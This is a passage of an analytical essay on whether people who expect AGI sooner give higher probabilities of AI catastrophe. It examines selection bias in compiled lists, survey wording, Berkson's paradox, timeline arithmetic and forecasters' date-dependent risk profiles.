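On that scale, the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 / √(n − 3) in each direction, where n is the number of people. With 12 people that is 0.65, so z runs from −0.88 to 0.42. Converting back gives an interval for the correlation from about −0.7 to 0.4. The data are compatible with a strong tendency for early dates to go with high p(doom), with no tendency, and with a moderate tendency in the opposite direction. If the 12 doom figures were shuffled at random among the names, the coefficient would be at least as far from zero as the observed one nearly half the time.

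With 12 people, even a larger correlation of 0.4 would have been inconclusive, because its interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.8. For the interval to exclude zero, a correlation of 0.4 would need about 25 people, and one of −0.23 would need about 76. The encyclopedia table has only 39 people in total, many of whom have no usable AGI date.

The real uncertainty is greater than the interval suggests, because the formula assumes a random sample and this sample includes only people who happened to state both figures in public. The formula also assumes that they formed their opinions independently, but at least three of them did not. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others, and he writes that he mostly defers to the current timelines of Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, although he prefers a colleague's later dates to Kokotajlo's own.

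Mann's date may come from Kokotajlo. In the *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* transcript, Mann says he mostly defers to the superforecasters, and names Metaculus. He then jokes that their forecast has moved to 2028 but they didn't want to change the name because they had already bought the domain. That fits *AI 2027* very well, but not Metaculus, a site with forecasts on thousands of questions. If he meant *AI 2027*, the table counts one forecast twice, once beside Kokotajlo's p(doom) of 75 percent and once beside Mann's 5 percent.

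## Who gets onto the lists

Few people with an opinion about AI appear on a compiled list. To get onto one, a person has to form a number and say it in public, usually because somebody asked, and then an outlet has to quote it and a compiler has to add it. Each step favors some opinions over others, so a list can show higher p(doom)s or earlier AGI dates than AI researchers in general would give, or a correlation between the two that doesn't exist among those researchers.

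### From an opinion to an entry

Most AI researchers haven't thought hard about either number. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Only 7.6 percent said they had given a great deal of thought to when human-level AI would arrive, and 10.3 percent to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. Whether their worry came from thinking about the risks or led them to do so, people who have a number ready when an interviewer asks are probably more worried than their colleagues.

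Skeptics often object to being asked for a probability instead of giving one. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". In the same article, Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, argued that an attempt to assemble a deadly virus would more likely fail than work. Both arguments suggest a low p(doom), but neither gives a number that a table could list. The philosopher David Thorstad, another skeptic, gave 0.00002 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2070, but only when pressed for a figure, and the encyclopedia table doesn't include him.

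People with a number must then be willing to say it publicly. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the nonprofit Palisade Research released video interviews with current and former employees of the big laboratories. The Czech site Smartmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* ("Human extinction is possible, says a former researcher at big AI laboratories"), relays Palisade's account of how it found them. Palisade said that it used its own contacts, that the people who agreed were mostly those with something to say, and that a disproportionate number came from safety teams. An employee who thinks the danger is negligible has little reason to sit for such an interview. Geoffrey Irving compared the chance of extinction to a coin flip in one of these interviews, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more, a figure he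 called absurdly high.

Podcast hosts decide whom to ask. Four of the 39 people in the encyclopedia table come from *Doom Debates*: Vitalik Buterin (12 percent); Andrew Critch, a founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (85 percent); David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto (85 percent); and the streamer Destiny (5 percent). Despite its name, the show did not supply only high figures. Two of the four are above the table's median of 20 percent and two are below it, so removing them doesn't change the median. The interview may still affect a guest's answer. According to the title of his episode, Destiny raised his p(doom) at the end.

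Journalists then choose which remarks to repeat, and a number makes a good headline. The L.A. Times based the title of *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) on Evan Hubinger's ">10%." To explain the danger, the article quoted David Krueger, a machine learning professor whose own p(doom) is 75 percent. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) also reported Paul Christiano's warning that week of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." A compiler can't add that warning to a list of percentages because it doesn't include a number.

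Compilers tend to add people their readers have heard of, which probably explains why the encyclopedia table includes Destiny, the journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, and the statistician Nate Silver. These four may seem the least qualified people in the table. Removing them raises the median from 20 to 27.5 percent, because their figures are all between 5 and 10 percent (using the midpoints of ranges). The table also omits at least three *Doom Debates* guests who gave figures: Robin Hanson and Dean Ball, whose figures were very low, and Justin Helps, whose figure was very high. A single contributor can also heavily influence a list. For example, AI Impacts thanks one person for finding many of the quotations in its collection of developers' views.

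### What speakers gain from their numbers

Executives and campaigners have reasons to give particular numbers whatever they believe. An executive who says AGI is near makes the company look more valuable. Someone campaigning for a pause benefits from an early date and a high p(doom), because a distant or unlikely disaster doesn't seem to call for a pause now. A low p(doom) can benefit technology investors, who could lose money if fear of AI led to strict regulation. Marc Andreessen, who says zero, co-founded a venture capital firm.

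Critics of the AI industry say that doom talk is advertising. *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction* (Crouse, 2025) mentions the theory that it is "grim marketing", since a product seems more powerful if people believe it might destroy the world. The charge came up again in September 2026, when Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either calculated fear marketing or a terrible blunder.

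Axios responds that influential people such as Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei have been saying the same thing for years. Musk and Amodei are weak examples because both run AI companies. Hinton is a better one because he left Google in 2023 and has warned about the technology ever since. In her Palisade interview, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be wary of her because an AI lab pays her salary.

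The numbers don't fit well with the theory that executives use p(doom) to sell AI. If they did, we would expect some of the highest figures to be theirs. But none of the seven people listed above 80 percent runs a company building frontier AI. The ranges listed for Amodei, Musk and Benjamin Mann all lie between 0 and 30 percent, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis gave no percentage. Researchers who answer anonymously can't promote themselves or their employers, yet their median answer in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was still 10 percent. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development, which is hard to explain as marketing.

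Commercial incentives more plausibly influence the AGI dates. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts industry leaders, who expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, with a panel of experts who expect it later. Inside knowledge could also explain this gap.

### Entries since the resignation

Coxon's post could have filled the encyclopedia table with frightening numbers. Four entries have dates between September 8, 2026, when he posted it, and the end of November:

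| Person | p(doom) | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evan Hubinger | >10% | September 8 |
| Founder of 15.ai | <1% | September 10 |
| Geoffrey Irving | 50% | October 15 |
| Scott Aaronson | 5–50% | October 27 |

These are not all of the same kind, and the table's median is 20 percent with or without them. AI Impacts had already listed one of them, Aaronson, at 2 percent in 2023. The editors also left out some high figures from the same weeks. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a 70 percent chance of extinction within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

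The publicity affected the statement pairs more. Of these four people, only Irving has a usable AGI date, and he combines a very early date with a high p(doom). The rank correlation among the 12 pairs is −0.23, and removing him weakens it to −0.09. The new entries were mixed, but the only one that could be paired happened to fit the idea that early dates go with high p(doom).

### How high the p(doom)s are

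Surveys and forecasting tournaments show how much the compiled figures differ from those of larger groups. This comparison uses 36 entries from the encyclopedia table. It leaves out Altman and Hassabis, who gave no number, and Holden Karnofsky, whose range wasn't his own estimate. Ranges count at their midpoints, one-sided bounds at their limits, and Hinton's entry at 15 percent.

| Who answered | What the number covers | Median | Mean |
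| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 people in the encyclopedia table | whatever each person meant | 20% | about 36% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | the same, with no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | the same, with no time limit | 10% | 18% |
| AI experts in a 2022 tournament | extinction by 2100 | 3% | not given |
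| Superforecasters in the same tournament | extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | not given |

The table's median is two to four times the researchers' median and more than 50 times the superforecasters'. It is much closer to the median of 25 percent that 59 attendees at a summit for people working on existential risk gave for human extinction by 2100.

The encyclopedia table differs most from the surveyed researchers at the high end. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the researchers' December 2024 answers as 1, 10 and 25 percent. In the table they are about 9, 20 and 72 percent. Fourteen of the 36 people in the table are at 50 percent or more, and only four are at 1 percent or less, whereas a quarter of the surveyed researchers were that low. If the table is supposed to represent AI researchers, it has too many very worried people and too few who think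 the danger is tiny.

Some of this difference arises because the questions differed. Everyone in the tournament estimated the probability of extinction, while the researchers' estimates also covered permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. The table combines estimates of both with estimates of broader outcomes. Small changes in wording also affect survey answers. Grace and colleagues asked one group about extinction or disempowerment from any future AI advances, and another about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet 51 percent of the people asked about loss of control gave it a probability of at least 10 percent, compared with 47 percent of those asked the general question.

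AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods treats the answers to its four extinction questions as similar, because three had medians of 5 percent and one had a median of 10 percent. The answers are good evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously, but they are less reliable for comparing researchers with a compiled list, since a change of wording was enough to double the median.

The form of the answer can matter even more. In the 2022 tournament, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events, such as lightning strikes. AI researchers' estimates probably vary less, since they work with numbers. But podcast hosts ask for a percentage without giving such examples, and a guest who hasn't just considered any is unlikely to answer 0.0001%.

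The benchmark surveys aren't perfect samples either. In 2023, 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took its survey, and only about a tenth did so for the 2024 edition. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' summary of the 2024 edition, describes the respondents as people who had published at top AI venues. To avoid over-representing people with strong opinions in 2023, AI Impacts described the topic in its invitations only as the future of AI progress and gave respondents $50 or an equivalent reward. It also compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that people employed in industry were only 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Most of the demographic differences it checked had no significant relation to people's forecasts, and it found no sign of a bias large enough to change the overall results.

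*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that was polled without such precautions. It answered almost the same question that the researchers had answered in 2023. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60 percent band and its mean was 50.5 percent, while the researchers' median was 5 percent. The wording, the answer format and the two-year gap may explain part of the difference, but events and podcasts about AI doom mostly attract people who already think the subject is important.

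The tournament has a different weakness, which is that it took place in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Superforecasters have since become more impressed by AI and may no longer give 0.38 percent. In the spring of 2026, their median forecast was that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, while the experts' median was 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

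### How early the dates are

The dates on compiled lists also look extreme at first. At least five of the seven forecasts in El Louadi and Ben Romdhane's table end by 2030, and the median is about 2028 or 2029. The 2023 survey's median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, about 18 years later.

But two adjustments shrink the gap a great deal. The first is for question wording, because AI Impacts asked about dates in two ways. Researchers who estimated the chance of human-level AI by fixed years put the 50 percent point 34 years away. Those who named the year when the chance would reach 50 percent put it 17 years away, in 2040. An interviewer's question, "When will we get AGI?", is much closer to the second version.

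The second adjustment is for time, because the compiled forecasts are from 2024 and 2025. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. If researchers had moved by the same eight years, their date would have gone from 2040 to 2032, only three or four years later than the middle of the compiled table. This calculation is rough, since researchers may change their minds more slowly than forecasters on a website, and "every task" is a demanding definition of AGI. Still, it suggests that most of the 18-year gap could come from how and when the question was asked, and much less from selection.

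The survey's dates could also be biased. Sarma and colleagues point out that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential, which would make the dates too early. The low turnout from industry could make them too late. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that those in universities were more skeptical of explosive growth in AI than those at frontier laboratories. A compiler who mostly records laboratory employees will probably collect earlier dates than one who mostly records academics.

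An older collection is a more direct test of whether public statements give early dates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, gathered 257 published predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed them in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third of the timelines put human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates were similar to non-experts', so Armstrong and Sotala doubted that expertise was helping.

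AI Impacts later edited the MIRI collection and divided the predictors into narrower groups. Researchers who worked on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. The gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of each group but sixty years or more between the least optimistic. People who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to choose it as a career, so a sample of AGI specialists would lean toward early dates even if all of them made public predictions. AI Impacts also found that public predictions were earlier than survey answers, as one would expect if people are more eager to announce that AGI is coming soon than that it isn't, but the medians seemed to differ by less than a decade.

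Selection seems to have distorted the p(doom)s more than the dates. Wording alone is hard to credit with doubling or quadrupling the median p(doom), but the dates differ by only a few years, which might have happened without selection.

### How selection can create a correlation

A list whose p(doom)s are too high and whose dates are too early may still show the right correlation between them, depending on which combinations of the two beliefs get people onto the list.

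Imagine 1,000 people. Thirty percent expect AGI early, 20 percent have a high p(doom), and the two beliefs are independent:

| | High p(doom) | Low p(doom) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early AGI date | 60 | 240 |
| Late AGI date | 140 | 560 |

One in five people in each row has a high p(doom), so the odds are 1 to 4 whether someone expects AGI early or late. The odds ratio, which is the top row's odds divided by the bottom row's, is therefore 1, meaning there is no link between the two beliefs.

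Now suppose a compiler lists only some of these people. Selection multiplies the odds ratio by

(early-high rate × late-low rate) / (early-low rate × late-high rate)

where each rate is the share of that group who reach the list. If the rates are 20 percent for early-high, 10 percent for late-low and 5 percent for each of the other two groups, this comes to (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.05) = 8. The list then has 87 people:

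| | High p(doom) | Low p(doom) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early AGI date | 12 | 12 |
| Late AGI date | 7 | 56 |

Among the original 1,000 people, expecting AGI early is not correlated with having a high p(doom). But among those listed, half of the people who expect AGI early have a high p(doom), compared with only one in nine of those who expect it late, so a reader would naturally conclude that the two beliefs are correlated.

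News coverage can favor people whose views contrast sharply. A reporter covering a warning about AI wants someone who thinks it may kill us within a few years and, for balance, someone who thinks the whole idea is science fiction. Debate shows also need this contrast. A person who expects AGI in three years and thinks it will be fine is a less obvious opponent for someone who fears AI may soon kill us, and a warning about AGI 50 years away doesn't seem urgent.

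Selection can also reverse the apparent relation. If the rate is 20 percent for every group except late-low, where it is 2 percent, the factor is (0.20 × 0.02) / (0.20 × 0.20) = 0.1. The list has about 99 people, and this time those who expect AGI late appear far more worried:

| | High p(doom) | Low p(doom) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early AGI date | 12 | 48 |
| Late AGI date | 28 | about 11 |

Selecting people for either of two traits can make the traits look negatively related, which statisticians call Berkson's paradox. It happens here because either an early AGI date or a high p(doom) is enough to make someone worth listing. An executive who expects AGI soon is of interest even if he isn't worried, as is a safety researcher with a high p(doom) who thinks AGI is decades away. Podcasts on AI safety seldom invite researchers who think AGI is remote and harmless, because they have no striking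 forecast to announce.

Selection doesn't always affect the correlation. Suppose expecting AGI early makes people four times as likely to reach a list, and a high p(doom) independently makes them three times as likely. If 1 percent of the late-low group is listed, then 3 percent of late-high, 4 percent of early-low and 12 percent of early-high are too, and the factor is (0.12 × 0.01) / (0.04 × 0.03) = 1. About 63 percent of the listed people would expect AGI early, instead of 30, and 43 percent would have a high p(doom), instead of 20. The list would greatly overstate both shares but correctly show no link between the two views.

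A fairly mild preference for particular combinations of views can mislead. If people with early AGI dates and high p(doom), and people with late dates and low p(doom), were twice as likely to be listed as the other two groups, the odds ratio would be 4 and the rank correlation between AGI date and p(doom) would be about −0.25. The correlation among the 12 pairs is −0.23, so this kind of selection could produce the whole result without any real link between the two.

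Selection could just as well be hiding a link. Yann LeCun is the only well-known skeptic among the 12, and the share of very low p(doom)s in the encyclopedia table is less than half the share in the 2024 survey. If most of the missing people with low p(doom)s expect AGI late, a fuller list would have a stronger negative correlation. If many of them expect AGI soon and think it will be safe, adding them would weaken the correlation. The survey's quartiles can't settle this, because they show how many researchers have a low p(doom) but not when those researchers expect AGI.

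## What could explain a link between early dates and high doom

Selection alone could produce a link as strong as the −0.23 among the 12 pairs. If a much better sample still showed that people who expect AGI soon give higher p(doom)s, there would be several possible explanations. An early AGI might be more dangerous than a late one, or a general mood about AI might affect both answers. The p(doom) might also depend arithmetically on the date, or AI experts might belong to camps that disagree about both dates and dangers. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they would produce different patterns.

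### Less time to prepare

In a comment on *Against a General Factor of Doom* (2022), by Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that AGI is more dangerous if it comes soon, because the world has less time to prepare, react, and correct failures and bugs. He wrote that AGI dates, p(doom) and takeoff speed (how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it) "really should be heavily correlated". He was a bit surprised that people's views on them weren't more correlated already.

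Kokotajlo's second reason for linking an early date to a high p(doom) is takeoff speed. He thinks the date depends mainly on how hard AGI is to build. If it is hard, AI will improve gradually and people will have years to study systems nearly as capable as AGI. If it is easy, AGI will arrive early and the final progress towards it will be fast. Paul Christiano has argued that a slow takeoff can also bring AGI forward, because weaker AI systems speed up research. Kokotajlo accepted this but thought the effect too weak to cancel the others.

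In another exchange that year, Kokotajlo told Christiano how he thought a later date would help. Christiano gave a singularity about a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. Kokotajlo didn't expect it to take that long, but he imagined 2035 under that forecast, with humans still in control and the singularity at least five years off. Alignment researchers would have had 13 more years, minor disasters would have served as warnings, and governments would probably have signed treaties. He gave that world a better than even chance of turning out well.

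If Kokotajlo is right, the link should still appear when everyone gives a conditional p(doom), because the danger of AGI itself depends on when it arrives. People who move their AGI dates later should also lower their p(doom)s, and vice versa.

### One mood behind every answer

Heninger suspected that many people don't work out a separate answer to each question. The idea came from a 2019 survey of climate experts, in which those who expected severe damage and had little confidence in current efforts to cut emissions were more opposed to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. This seemed backwards to him, because people who think the current plan is failing should be keener to research another one. He guessed that each expert had an overall sense of how bad things were and based every answer on it. He called this a "general factor of doom".

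A gloomy general impression of AI could lead someone to give both an early date and a high chance of doom. Such a person would say that AGI is near, that it will be hard to control and that governments will fail to respond, without having reasoned from any of these to the others. This resembles the halo effect, in which one good impression of a person makes people think well of everything else about them.

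Two commenters offered explanations of the climate result that don't depend on mood. One suggested that experts who favor cutting emissions see geoengineering as a rival solution, and people tend to be pessimistic about rivals to the solution they prefer. The other pointed out that the survey measured opposition to geoengineering, not whether experts expected it to fail. An expert might oppose it because it could work well enough to weaken the case for cutting emissions. Both explanations seem at least as plausible as Heninger's guess, so the survey is a useful illustration of that guess but weak evidence for it.

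As a better test, Heninger proposed asking people several questions that bear on doom but have no obvious connection to one another. For climate, he suggested asking how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with 1°C of warming, how many people a 50-centimeter rise in sea level would displace, how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040, and how plants would grow if particles in the stratosphere scattered 2 percent of sunlight. Someone with a detailed model of the world should give some hopeful answers and some gloomy ones. If the same people gave the gloomy answer every time, that would suggest a general factor.

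His list for AI has nine questions, including when AGI will arrive, how fast the takeoff will be, how hard it is to teach an AI values, and how hard it is to design and enforce rules for AI research. In a footnote, he suggested randomly choosing a gloomy or hopeful answer to each and trying to write a plausible future from the result. There are 512 possible combinations. If many of them make sense, it is odd that people's forecasts cluster around those that are gloomy or hopeful throughout.

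Heninger had only a vague impression that they do, and no good evidence. He spot-checked three pairs of questions in AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, and the answers didn't look correlated. One pair was almost the same as the one at issue here: the chance of human-level AI within ten years, and the chance of human extinction because people lose control of it. He gave no correlation coefficients, but the check still counts against a strong link among researchers in general, whatever its cause, and so against Kokotajlo's view as well. Heninger thought the survey probably couldn't settle the matter for AI safety researchers, who have thought much more about these questions. He wasn't sure whether the machine learning researchers were using several detailed models or didn't have even a simple one.

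The strongest objection to the test came from a commenter called leogao, who said that his own answers were correlated because they came from one underlying model. Answers to many of the nine questions depend on the same model, so a coherent thinker's answers should correlate. He added that people who are good at finding the truth should end up agreeing on most questions, with a few real disagreements left over. We would therefore expect correlated answers whether they came from a mood or from careful thought.

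Another commenter, Richard Korzekwa, found a way to separate the two. Some people believe that AI research, if it continues as it is, will fall into AGI with little warning. This belief implies early dates, a fast takeoff and great difficulty in getting alignment right the first time, so a correlation among those answers is innocent. But Korzekwa listed four other gloomy views that it doesn't obviously imply:

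- warning shots (small AI disasters) will not improve anyone's behavior at all
- somebody will pour resources into AGI even if others make a serious effort to prevent it
- narrow AI, which does only particular tasks, hardly matters strategically
- computing power will almost certainly keep getting cheaper at about the current rate

Kokotajlo agreed that in theory these should be only mildly correlated with people's dates, and that a survey should measure the actual correlation. A strong correlation between early AGI dates and, say, contempt for warning shots would suggest that mood influences both answers. Compiled lists can't be used for this test because they give only an AGI date and a doom probability for each person.

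### The date inside the number

Neither mood nor preparation time is needed to explain the link if the p(doom) covers a fixed period. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that the risk from superintelligence this century depends partly on the chance that somebody builds it this century. A p(doom) with a deadline therefore already includes a forecast of whether the AI will be built by then.

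Yoshua Bengio's 20 percent shows how this works. His 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade and his better-than-even chance of a large-scale attack on humanity multiply to at least 25 percent. A third factor of 0.8, perhaps the chance that such an attack ends in catastrophe, would give his answer:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20

The third factor is a guess, but the conditional figure doesn't depend on it. If his p(doom) for the decade is 20 percent and AGI is the only route to doom, his chance of doom given AGI is 0.20 / 0.5 = 40 percent.

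The 40 percent now stays fixed, and only the date changes. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant and the median wait is *m* years, the chance that AGI arrives within *T* years is 1 − 0.5^(T/m). This calculation also assumes that any catastrophe follows soon after AGI.

| Median wait for AGI | Chance of AGI within 10 years | p(doom), next 10 years | p(doom), next 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
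| 5 years | 75% | 30% | 40% |
| 10 years (Bengio) | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 20 years | 29% | 12% | 39% |
| 40 years | 16% | 6% | 33% |

All four people in this table agree about how dangerous AGI is. Over ten years, the person with the earliest AGI date has a p(doom) nearly five times as high as the person with the latest, but over a hundred years the difference almost disappears. So if arithmetic explains the link between early dates and high doom, the link should be strong among short-horizon figures, weak among figures for the whole century, and absent among conditional figures. A list that mixes all three kinds could show almost any relationship between dates and p(doom).

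The February 2026 survey asked 59 summit attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. None of them gave a median AGI date later than 2045, which leaves at least 55 years before the cutoff, so the cutoff should contribute very little to any link between dates and risk. Earlier dates still went with higher risk estimates (correlation −0.25). If that link is real, something besides the cutoff is producing it, but the sample is small (the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.01) and the question covered disasters from any cause.

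### Two camps

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and had 111 respondents. About two-thirds were academics. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was also a fellow. He asked how familiar people were with eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. He drew the statements from objections raised in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers.

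The answers formed two clusters. People in the "controllable tool" cluster tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that people generally overstate the risk of catastrophe. Those in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

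Familiarity with safety research was associated with the second cluster. Of the people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn a bad AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suspects that some skeptics haven't encountered the arguments, and Growiec and Prettner repeat this interpretation in their paper on p(doom). But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and the correlation can't show which came first.

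Field's results are hard to use in a list that pairs AGI dates with p(doom), mainly because he never asked when people expected AGI. His "timelines" question was about when we *should* build it, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". People who wanted AGI soon were less worried. Their average agreement that we can always turn AI off was 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built. Someone who took "shorter timelines" in his summary to mean earlier forecasts would wrongly report that early dates go with *low* p(doom).

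The closest Field's survey came to asking for a date was the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Forty-two percent of respondents agreed, and Field calls this belief highly correlated with others in the survey. But the statement combines distance and worry. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 and is very worried about it would disagree, as would someone who expects it next year. The wording therefore accounts for part of any correlation between answers to this statement and worry about AGI.

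The group averages for that statement, and for two others related to dates and danger, show how camps might create a link:

| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

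Safety researchers were the least likely to say AGI was far away, the most likely to think existing methods would get there, and by far the most worried. Pooling them with everyone else would produce a link between early dates and high p(doom) even if there were no link within any group. The pattern does not hold between academics and people in industry. Those in industry were slightly less inclined to say AGI was too far away, but more inclined to say the risks were overstated. The groups are also very small. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people.

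Field's survey also included a small experiment in which each person read one of four randomly assigned texts and then rated the statements again. One text, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, describes a vivid near-future scenario. Another was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. If expecting AGI sooner makes people more worried, as Kokotajlo's argument implies, we might have expected the Aschenbrenner text to change opinions more than the others did. But five minutes of reading may not have changed anyone's date, so this is only slight evidence for entrenched camps.

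### How much the date can move the risk

Kokotajlo's explanation can be tested for size if people say how dangerous AGI would be at different arrival dates. In September 2022 elifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, asked forum users exactly that. He is the forecaster Eli Lifland, later one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*. His own answers, with the chance he gave to each period, were:

| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival then | Chance of existential catastrophe if so |
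| --- | --- | --- |
| before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% |
| after 2060 | 38% | 45% |

Multiplying across and adding up gives 50.45 percent, which matches the overall figure of about 50 percent that he started from.

The slope is gentle because he thought extra time would help in only some of the futures where things go well. He gave a 10 percent chance that alignment turns out to be fairly easy, in which case the date hardly matters. He gave another 20 percent to solving it mainly through hard technical work, where a later date would probably help by letting the field grow. In the last 20 percent, technical work succeeds with strong help from governance. He wasn't sure delay would help at all in that case, because it might bring more warning shots but might also put less cautious developers in the lead.

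On this profile, moving AGI from the 2030s to after 2060 lowers the risk by 10 points. Moving it from the earliest period lowers the risk by 20, but that period has passed, and among dates still in the future the largest possible difference is 15. Real forecasts are spread over several periods, which shrinks the effect further. Someone who gives 60 percent to 2025–2030, 30 percent to the 2030s and 10 percent to 2040–2060 would have a p(doom) of 57.5 percent. Someone who gives 5 percent to the 2030s, 25 percent to 2040–2060 and 70 percent to later dates would have about 47 percent. That difference of 11 points can't account for the range in the encyclopedia table, which runs from under 1 percent to over 90.

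But Lifland's profile is unusually flat. The table below compares it with those of some other people in the thread and with what appears to be the combined Metaculus forecast on the same question, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022).

| Who answered | Before 2025 | 2025–2030 | 2030–2040 | 2040–2060 | After 2060 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
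| Lifland | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Kokotajlo | 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 73% | 53% | 41% | 30% | 28% |
| Korzekwa | 59% | 39% | 27% | 18% | 14% |
| tamera | 75% | 67% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Quintin Pope | 7% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Median of 31 people | 85% | 75% | 63% | 46% | about 34% |
| Metaculus | 50% | 50% | 28% | 16% | 15% |

The 31 people answered for all five periods, and anyone who voted twice is counted once. Their estimates were a median of 45 points lower for an arrival after 2060 than for one in 2025–2030, a fall three times as large as Lifland's. Only four of the 31 had a smaller fall than he did, and one person's estimate rose, from 18 to 45 percent. Someone outside the 31, who skipped two periods, also gave a higher estimate for a later arrival, with 28 percent for before 2025 and 63 percent for after 2060. The usual answer in the thread was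 therefore that the date matters a great deal.

Even so, people's answers for the same date differed about as much as changing the date could change one person's answer. For an arrival in 2025–2030, the 31 answers ranged from 3 to 99 percent. For every date, Pope gave at most 7 percent and Kokotajlo gave at least 50, so Kokotajlo would still be far more worried if they swapped AGI dates.

These profiles can also show how strong a correlation to expect. Suppose that about half of the 31 people, chosen at random, were certain that AGI would arrive in 2025–2030 and the rest were certain that it would arrive after 2060. If each gave the matching figure from their own profile, the correlation between date and p(doom) would be about −0.64. If everyone's estimate fell by only 15 points from the early dates to the late ones, like Lifland's, and people disagreed with one another as much as before,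 the correlation would be about −0.32, and dates would explain roughly a tenth of the variation in p(doom). Real dates lie closer together than these extremes, which would weaken both correlations. A figure like the summit's −0.25 is therefore consistent with a real but modest effect, and much harder to reconcile with everyone having a steep profile.

The profiles may understate how much p(doom) differs between people who sincerely hold early and late dates. Kokotajlo noticed that his own p(doom) for late arrivals was higher than he expected, because being told that AGI arrives in 2042 is different from having believed all along that it would take that long. He expected AGI soon, so when he imagined it arriving in 2042, he partly imagined strange histories, such as an accident in 2025 that leads to a 15-year ban until North Korea builds it. By then AGI would be cheap to build and the takeoff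 fast. He said his overall p(doom) would be below 50 percent if he shared the researcher Ajeya Cotra's later forecast.

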